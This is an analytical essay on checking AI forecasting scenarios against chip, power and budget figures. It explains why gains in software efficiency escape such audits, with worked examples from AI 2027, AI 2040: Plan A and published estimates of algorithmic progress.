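# Software progress in AI scenarios and the limits of physical audits

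## What a physical audit checks and how software gains enter the sum

People who forecast AI often write scenarios, dated stories in which AI systems grow more capable year by year and affect work, science or war. Nobody can test such a story until its dates arrive, but training and running AI takes chips, electricity, buildings and money, which other people track. In a physical audit, the auditor works out the chip stock, power draw and budget that a scenario states or implies, and compares each with known production and growth rates.

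A physical audit works well for hardware but badly for software. AI in a scenario may improve because its developers bought more chips or because they found a better way to train it, and a better training method does not show up as new infrastructure, such as a power plant.

### A small audit

Suppose a scenario has one company running 30 million H100-equivalents at a single site in January 2028. Most of the measures for checking such a scenario come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the chip that led the 2023 surge in AI hardware. An auditor can use this unit to add up the computing power of chips of different makes.

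- By late 2025 customers worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The scenario puts twice that in one place.
- The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. The single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found, and two more doublings would give about 6 million by January 2028.
- Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts (GW), by an earlier estimate from Epoch AI. At that ratio 30 million would need some 47 GW. Newer chips would bring the figure down, but all the AI computing in the world drew only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.
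- At a typical capital cost of around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the bill comes to about $1.4 trillion.

So the scenario fails. It would probably have passed with a figure of 4 million, because Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site alone to reach 3.7 million by that month.

The estimates used to check claims also contain errors. Epoch AI infers much of a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and warns that the real cooling capacity could be twice or half what its model gives. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or less. This margin is acceptable for an audit, because an error of a factor of two cannot account for a claim that is five times too high.

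An audit can also check a scenario against construction times. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey produced with advice from more than 30 governments and international bodies. A scenario set two years ahead can therefore rely only on factories that already exist or are under construction.

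### The current physical rates

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Growth of 5× a year is 0.70 OOMs a year, because 10 to the power 0.70 is about 5. The unit is handy here because factors multiply while their OOMs add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard, had these figures in November 2026:

| Quantity | Figure | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× a year | 0.70 |
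| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× a year | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× a year | 0.17 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× a year | 0.54 |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | about 2 years | – |

"Compute" means computing power, or the amount of calculation it delivers. The rows are roughly consistent with each other. Spending 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar gives 5.2 times as much training compute, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 5×.

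The growth rates in the top two rows cannot both continue indefinitely. If the largest training runs grow 5× a year while chip sales grow 2.5×, the runs must either use a rising share of the world's chips or last longer, and both have limits. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that one company may hold between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. They also report that training runs with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, look feasible by 2030 if investment holds up. Growth of 5× a year from 2023 to 2030 would multiply compute by about 78,000, which is most of that increase. Anyone proposing a scenario in which training compute grows much faster than 5× a year through 2030 therefore needs to explain where the chips would come from.

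### Effective compute

Software enters through a single multiplication:

effective compute = C × A

C is the physical compute used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps). A is the efficiency of the software relative to a reference year, where "software" covers algorithms, training methods and data. If A is 10, one FLOP today achieves as much as ten did in the reference year.

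Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and that software became 25 times as efficient. They multiplied the two to get a combined gain of 7.5 million times. They defined the software gain by comparing the compute that the 2018 systems used with the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to match them. The 2012 methods could be scaled up with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

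A developer can reach a given capability by raising either factor. If a capability requires 10^27 effective FLOP, a developer using reference-year software (A = 1) needs 10^27 real FLOP. With A = 10, the developer needs only 10^26, which takes a tenth of the chips or a tenth of the time. Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute.

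If C grows 5× a year, as it does now, and A grows 3× a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, then effective compute grows 15× a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs. After three years, C has grown 125-fold, A 27-fold and effective compute 3,375-fold. An auditor with building permits, chip sales and company accounts can confirm or reject the 125-fold growth in C, but those records don't directly measure the 27-fold growth in A.

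That split is close to the historical one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold since 2014, and that physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the scaling.

A physical audit can mislead when a scenario shifts growth from C to A. If chips run short and C can grow only 2.5× a year, the writer can set software growth at 6× and get the same 15×. The scenario now implies fewer chips, less power and a smaller budget, so it passes the audit more easily, even though it is no more likely. In the limit, C stays flat and all the growth comes from A. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software alone could plausibly accelerate progress on a fixed stock of hardware. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* draw on the same idea.

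Shifting growth to software may be legitimate. Bengio and colleagues expect that if investment dried up, further gains in capability would depend more on algorithms. But an auditor has much less to check those gains against.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, expresses effective compute in the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. The last two terms multiply to give physical compute. Chip price lists and company accounts cover those two terms, but not software.

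### Compute-equivalent gain

To put a number on A, researchers need a way to express one improvement in units of compute. The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, worked out as follows:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute plus the improvement.
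3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues could often establish only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 20.

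A calculator improves a model's results on mathematics benchmarks but does little for its history essays, whereas more training compute tends to help with all kinds of tasks. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human ratings, is the extreme case of an uneven gain. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many more. Such a model has no single A, so a scenario that multiplies C by one number is averaging gains that differ widely between tasks.

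The software gain can also depend on how much compute the developer starts with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f rises with C, developers get part of the apparent software gain only by building a bigger cluster.

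### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) distinguishes two rates of software progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Release dates, benchmark scores and compute estimates are enough to measure it. Frontier progress is how fast better software raises the best capability anyone has reached, for a given growth in compute. This is harder to measure because it depends on how older methods would have performed with far more compute, as in Hernandez and Brown's thought experiment, and nobody in 2012 scaled up 2012 methods a million-fold.

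A scenario about unprecedented AI needs the frontier rate, but the data cover only the catch-up rate. The catch-up rate may well be higher, since followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho points out that this reduces the compute needed to match the large model, but a developer whose biggest run so far is 10^25 FLOP can't use it to get beyond what 10^25 FLOP already achieves.

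Catch-up curves may also understate software progress. Hernandez and Brown note that the cleverest step often comes before a capability exists, when there is no earlier result to measure against. They guess that scaling up a 2013 game-playing system until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. No catch-up curve for Go includes that factor.

### Building a model and running it

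So far efficiency has meant training efficiency, which is using less compute to build a model. Runtime efficiency (or inference efficiency) means using less compute to run the model once it exists, and it determines how many copies a given stock of chips can run. If each copy of an AI researcher occupies ten H100-equivalents, a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents can run 150,000 copies. If programmers halve the requirement, the same site can run 300,000, with no change visible in satellite images.

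Runtime gains may matter more than training efficiency in scenarios where AI does the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these gains to population growth among automated researchers. Without them, a more capable AI can take on more kinds of research task, but the same chips have to cover them all.

The two efficiencies can improve together, as in image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown found that both doubled roughly every 15 months. But some techniques improve one and worsen the other. One technique in Davidson and colleagues' survey generates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem, has a second model rate them and submits the best. This improved performance as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

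Training and inference efficiency gains are easy to confuse because their published rates look alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that efficiency doubles every six to eight months, and argues that they agree only by coincidence, because two concern training and the third concerns inference.

### Software as the remainder

Researchers infer A because no instrument measures it directly. They observe a model's capability, estimate the compute that went into it, work out how much compute the reference-year methods would have needed for the same result, and divide the second figure by the first. They credit software with any growth in capability that the compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output.

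Hernandez and Brown describe an early example of this practice, Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess and Go programs. It estimated how much playing strength a doubling of hardware added and attributed all the remaining improvement to software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) does something similar for runtime. It takes the fall in the price of using openly available models, divides out the fall in hardware prices, and treats the remaining factor of about 3 a year as algorithmic progress. That factor would also include any price reductions that came from hosting firms cutting their margins or keeping their chips busier.

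Because A is calculated as a remainder, it absorbs the errors in every other term. If a developer used three times as much compute as outsiders think, A comes out three times too high. Such undercounting is routine with distillation. Analysts usually count the compute for the small model but leave out the compute for the large model it was distilled from, so, as Ho notes, physical compute is counted as a software gain. Hardware improvements can also be mistaken for software gains. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a newer measure that includes memory and the links between chips. An auditor who counts only H100-equivalents would probably attribute the difference to better software.

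Even a clean measurement depends on small choices. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. But AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the measured reduction would have been 30 times instead of 44.

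Growth in training compute is therefore known much more precisely than software progress. Epoch's 90% interval for compute growth is 4× to 6× a year, or 64-fold to 216-fold over three years. Tadepalli notes that estimates of software progress differ by an order of magnitude. Even the narrower range of 3× to 10× a year compounds to between 27-fold and 1,000-fold over three years, with the same chips, power and budget in either case.

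## How AI scenarios place growth in software

Anyone writing a scenario has to pick a figure from that range or describe software progress in another unit. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses another unit. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company. During 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over the company's research, and by December it is a superintelligence, far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Separate supplements cover OpenBrain's chips and the speed at which its AI improves. An auditor can test much of the supplement on chips but very little of the one on improvement.

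### Chips, power and money in AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world stock will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. This growth of about 2.25× a year combines a 1.35× yearly gain in chip efficiency with a 1.65× yearly gain in the area of chip that factories produce. The tightest limits on the factories are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Taiwan's TSMC, the dominant chip manufacturer, had announced plans to expand its packaging 1.6× a year.

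OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute also grows, from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, or roughly 1.5× a year. Multiplying 2.25 by 1.5 gives the company 3.4× as much compute each year. By the end of 2027 it would have:

- 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents
- a power draw of about 10 GW, out of some 60 GW for AI worldwide
- compute costs of about $100 billion for the year, against revenue of $140 billion

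An auditor can check all of this. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and by Epoch AI's count customers had received roughly 15 million. World capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, a little faster than Dean's rate. A share of 15% to 20% is well within the 10% to 40% that the *International AI Safety Report* cites for a single company. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW of data centres would cost about $300 billion, but OpenBrain would not have to fund all of it, because in Dean's forecast cloud companies own most of the chips and rent them out. If the largest single site reaches 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, as the trend implies, OpenBrain would need about three sites of that size. The forecast is aggressive but would probably pass an audit.

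Dean is less sure how OpenBrain uses its chips, and calls that part a best guess. The share of the company's compute spent on research experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share spent on training runs falls from 40% to 20%. Satellite images of cooling equipment would not reveal this change.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, take up the story in March 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Three more milestones follow:

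- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole research job as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead again, by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and the superhuman AI researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

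For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI, assuming a fixed supply of chips and no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. They then estimate an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, a week of work yields what would otherwise take five weeks.

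| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

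The human-only times add up to 118 years. To turn them into calendar time, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier climb exponentially from one milestone's value to the next as the work proceeds. If a gap takes Y human-only years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the calendar time is:

Y × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

The 4-year gap takes 0.40 years, or about five months, the 19-year gap takes 0.30 years, and the 95-year gap takes 0.16 years, or just under two months. Getting from coder to superintelligence therefore takes about ten months, close to the nine in the story. The full simulation, which also includes the uncertainty in the human-only times, gives a median date for superintelligence of April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

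Hardware plays almost no part in this calculation, and the forecast assumes no increase in training compute. In Dean's figures for the same months, OpenBrain's average compute grows from 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 to 15 million in the fourth. Total training compute for its main line of models doubles, roughly, from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP. But a company growing 3.4× a year would more than double its compute in nine months even if its AI never learned to do research.

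If OpenBrain's AI got stuck in March at the level of a superhuman coder, the company's chips, power and bills in December would be much the same as in the scenario. Dean allows for AI helping to design chips, but this raises the efficiency of the average chip made in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. An auditor who has accepted the scenario up to March therefore has almost nothing new to test between March and December, when nearly everything important happens.

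### Where the numbers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the table mostly from judgement, with some small surveys and a simulation to combine the results.

The 4 years come from a list of things the superhuman coder might lack:

| What the coder still needs | Probability | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments that take no more compute | 25% | 2 years |
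| New training that would take much more compute | 30% | about 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | about 5 years |

Leaving out the case where the gap is zero, they approximate the mixture with a median of 4 years.

The 19 years depend on an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field will have put in about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time an AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher. They guess that reaching the superhuman AI researcher takes 5 more, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so they square that factor to get 2.25. This brings cumulative research to about 34 years, an increase of 19. If the earlier step took 10 years instead of 5, the same arithmetic would give 60 years instead of 19. They get the 95 years similarly, by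 assuming that the last gap is about one and a half times as large as the one before. Small changes in the assumptions compound here too, which is why the interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.

The estimate of the superhuman coder's multiplier assumes that coding gets about 100 times faster while experiments still take time to run. It then uses guesses about how much a research team could gain by moving chips quickly between projects, running smaller experiments, catching bugs early and testing more variables at once. The product is 5.8, which is lowered to 5 and described as "just a guess".

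Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the speedup from the superhuman AI researcher and got 417, 26 and 24. They set aside the 417 because it felt too high. The 26 starts from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. The pair lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more compute. They then extended it to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22% (the formula they print gives 26%). At that rate, researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress about 7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the 7 by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, then reduced the result because the copies would share blind spots.

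The 24 comes from a separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely and settled on 25. But both methods include the same factor of 2.5, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo and Lifland derived that factor from the answers of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are extrapolated from the 25 and also rely on that group's view of how much better the best researchers are than the median.

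Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected a slower start than in the simulation. Their combined estimate for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the simulation. Three of them expected the next step to take a year, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the forecast, saying that it relies substantially on intuition because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". They had already published a revised forecast, the AI Futures Model.

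### A million researchers on 6% of the chips

OpenBrain also has to run its automated researchers. Dean expects it to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligence by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on only 6% of its compute. A more detailed table in the same supplement is slightly more modest:

| | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
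| Compute for automated research (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, per copy | 230 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |

A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and moves less data for each token, which improves runtime efficiency.

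Dean assumes that OpenBrain will use the equivalent of about 10,000 units of a specialised chip, which no one had built in April 2025, at around $600,000 each. An auditor could look for that $6 billion order. But the figures in the table also depend on the model shrinking to a fifth of its size while it improves from the level of a median human researcher to superintelligence. Dean attributes this to an explosion in algorithmic efficiency, and argues that it is possible because the human brain may be equivalent to a model of only about 1 trillion parameters. If the model stayed at 10 trillion parameters, the same chips would run far fewer researchers at that speed, and an auditor counting chips would see no difference.

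### Why the forecast leaves hardware out

Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because its feedback loop is stronger than hardware's. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Forethought expects a software-driven acceleration to be especially fast because manufacturing would not hold it back. If they are right, the acceleration would not require new power plants, so a lack of them would not be evidence against it.

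A claim that falls outside a physical audit may have been designed to avoid it. The writer in the earlier example was avoiding the audit, because they raised software growth to 6× a year only to preserve the total. An auditor can check for this by reducing the number of chips in the scenario and seeing whether the writer changes the dates. If the writer keeps the dates and raises software growth to make up the difference, the software figure was probably never a real estimate.

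*AI 2027* does fairly well on this test. Its multipliers assume that OpenBrain has the compute Dean projects, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of the speed. Fewer chips would therefore delay superintelligence. They also think extra hardware would make a fast takeoff more likely, so leaving it out makes their conclusion harder to reach. *AI 2027* also gives a chip stock, power draw and budget for every year to 2027, which someone trying to avoid an audit would be unlikely to publish.

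So the software claims in *AI 2027* seem to fall outside the audit unintentionally. This is a reason to trust the forecasters' good faith, but it does not confirm the 19 years or the multiplier of 250.

### Years of research or orders of magnitude

Many earlier forecasters based their predictions on effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 report to predict when developers could train human-level AI. Davidson also used it in his report for Open Philanthropy, assuming that developers would reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new paradigm.

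Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they "haven't been thinking primarily in OOMs", and they do not convert their years of human-only research into a software gain. An auditor can't calculate that gain by multiplying 118 years by today's yearly rate of software progress, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect steep diminishing returns over most of those years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer milestones to orders of magnitude (OOMs) as a way to forecast software progress. Davidson's estimates rely mainly on catch-up progress, but they think the compute-equivalent gain at new capabilities matters more and could be vastly greater. For example, they think Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. Similarly, if no amount of compute could produce a superintelligence with the methods of 2027, the compute-equivalent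 gain of the methods that did produce one would be infinite. This is a reasonable objection to OOMs as a unit, but nobody can directly compare a forecast made in milestones with measured rates of software progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken the opposite approach in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He explicitly added up orders of magnitude (OOMs), counting about half an OOM a year from physical compute and another half from algorithmic efficiency. From 2023 to 2027, each would contribute two OOMs, for a combined 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. He kept a separate category, "unhobbling", for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer, and did not put it on the same scale. He also argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five OOMs or more, into a year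 or less.

Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude (OOMs) is no easier to confirm with building permits than the forecast in *AI 2027*, but it is much easier to dispute. He estimates that compute grows by half an OOM a year, which is below the 0.70 that Epoch AI now measures. He also estimates half an OOM a year for software, a factor of 3.2, which is near the bottom of the 3× to 10× range. For the fast year, a critic can ask what would have to be true for software to become 100,000 times as efficient on nearly the same chips. A critic of *AI 2027* first has to work out how large a gain 95 years of human-only progress would be.

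### A scenario that puts the growth back into chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the deal's central choice as a pause in software progress from about 2030, while compute keeps growing and accounts for the gains in capability.

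Chips suit a treaty for the same reasons they suit an audit. Only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, and every chip would then go to a site that both countries can inspect.

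Better software could make physical audits ineffective. Astral Codex Ten warns that an AI which needs a city-sized data centre today might later need only the hardware of a university department. A cheating country could then hide what it needed in a few scattered supercomputers, and inspectors who count chips would face the same difficulty as the auditor in *AI 2027*.

An auditor can test much more of a scenario when its growth comes from hardware instead of software. A supplement that Forethought quotes has the world's stock of AI compute growing by 0.7 OOMs (5×) a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year from 2034 to 2040, for a total increase of about four OOMs, or 10,000×. The 5× rate is roughly double the recent 2.6×. Chip factories take so long to build that much of the construction would have to start before 2030, unless AI and robots greatly speed up building. The scenario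 does assume explosive economic growth in the 2030s. It may well fail an audit on this point, but the auditor could identify exactly where it fails.

The plan cannot stop software progress just by counting chips. Companies may keep researching algorithms if they publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that this lets both compute and forbidden techniques accumulate. On its reading of AI Futures Project's estimates, every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after a 100-fold increase, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take a day. Forethought leans towards the reverse, at least at first, with governments freezing hardware and letting capability rise slowly through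 software. It concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and that AI which improves through added compute is probably easier to keep safe.

Some readers doubted that governments could restrain algorithms at all. One reader, replying to AI Futures Project's announcement, guessed that regulation would slow software progress by a factor of two at most. This reader had more faith in controls on chips, factories and lithography machines because these are physical objects.

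AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, accepts that a version of the plan that limited compute would be easier to enforce. The group doesn't know how much a ban on large experiments would slow software progress, and says governments may need a different measure if the effect is very small. It also wants ways to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, since a secret project with few chips could not use them. Its best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The group attributes most of that uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

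## Estimating the rate of software progress from released models

Most published rates of software progress come from studies of models that companies have released. Some researchers fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time, and take the software rate from the time term. Others pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Anson Ho, who has published estimates of both kinds, calls the first method "fancy statistics" and the second "lines on a graph" in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI.

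### Adding time to a scaling law

The statistical method starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model improves as its developer makes it bigger and trains it on more text:

L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers fit the other constants to data.

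This formula assumes that software never changes. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024, Ho and eight colleagues let it improve. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful at a steady rate, as if the developer had more of them:

L = E + p/(N × e^(gt))^α + q/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software progress raises effective compute at the rate g + h and halves the compute needed for a given loss every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

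Ho's group fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' results on two collections of Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In the preferred version, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g + h about 0.99, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round up to 3. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes for an update of the *AI 2027* timelines, gives the same result as 2.5× to 2.8×.

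The original interval runs from 1.8× to 6.3× per year. Ho's article for Epoch AI gives 1.5× to 64× per year for the same study, after a recalculation with updated data. The central estimate is still 3×.

The rate of software progress is hard to estimate partly because developers improved their software while they were increasing their compute. If every model from 2022 used more compute and better software than every model from 2018, many ways of dividing the improvement between compute and software fit the data about equally well.

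The steady rate is also a simplification. Ho's group added a separate term for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. They estimated that it helped as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of 22,000×, but no comparison in the data reaches 10,000×.

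### How much capability compute buys

Estimates of this kind divide how much models improve in a year when compute stays fixed by how much they improve when compute grows and software stays fixed. If extra compute improves models only a little, a year of better software is equivalent to a huge increase in compute. A small error in the second number can therefore change the estimate a lot.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the bottom number using models that shared the same software. Models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, so the researchers first combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve and reaches 50% when its capability equals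 the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho and colleagues then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is what compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. They estimated the software rate in three steps:

1. Estimate k within a family of models that one company trained with the same data and methods. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability.
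2. Use this k to calculate b for the other models, and find how fast b rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Convert that gain into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

So the central estimate is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on k:

| Source of k | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
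| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
| All models, allowing for release dates | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× |

The range is 1× to 50×, including the statistical error for each family. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but they found no good reason to leave it out.

The bottom two rows show the reason for comparing models within a family. A regression that ignores release dates attributes some of the gains from better software to compute, so its estimate of k is too high and its estimate of the software rate is too low. A regression that includes dates has to separate the effects of compute and software, which grew together, and this is the same problem as in the 2024 study. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem, but k then depends on 12 models from one company.

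### Following the cheapest model

The other method needs no theory of how capability depends on compute:

1. Choose a benchmark score.
2. List the models that reach it, in order of release.
3. Keep each model that took less training compute than every earlier one on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a line through the models that remain.

The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute requirement falls. Hernandez and Brown, for example, found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance.

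The estimated software gain depends heavily on the score chosen. The gain looks small if older software could have reached the score with a little more compute, and enormous if no realistic amount of compute would have been enough. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which re-examined the work on image recognition, found that estimates could vary by around a factor of ten for this reason.

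Ho and colleagues checked the method by running it on their own capability scale. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the median estimate was 10× a year, but estimates ranged from 2× to 400×. The estimate was 3× for the band from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400× for the band from 1.2 to 1.5. They also point out that the method can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million×, a year. The difference in compute shows that xAI used more than it needed to, but is weak evidence of how much anyone learned that month.

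Aaron Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher then fitted a line at every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two to three months.

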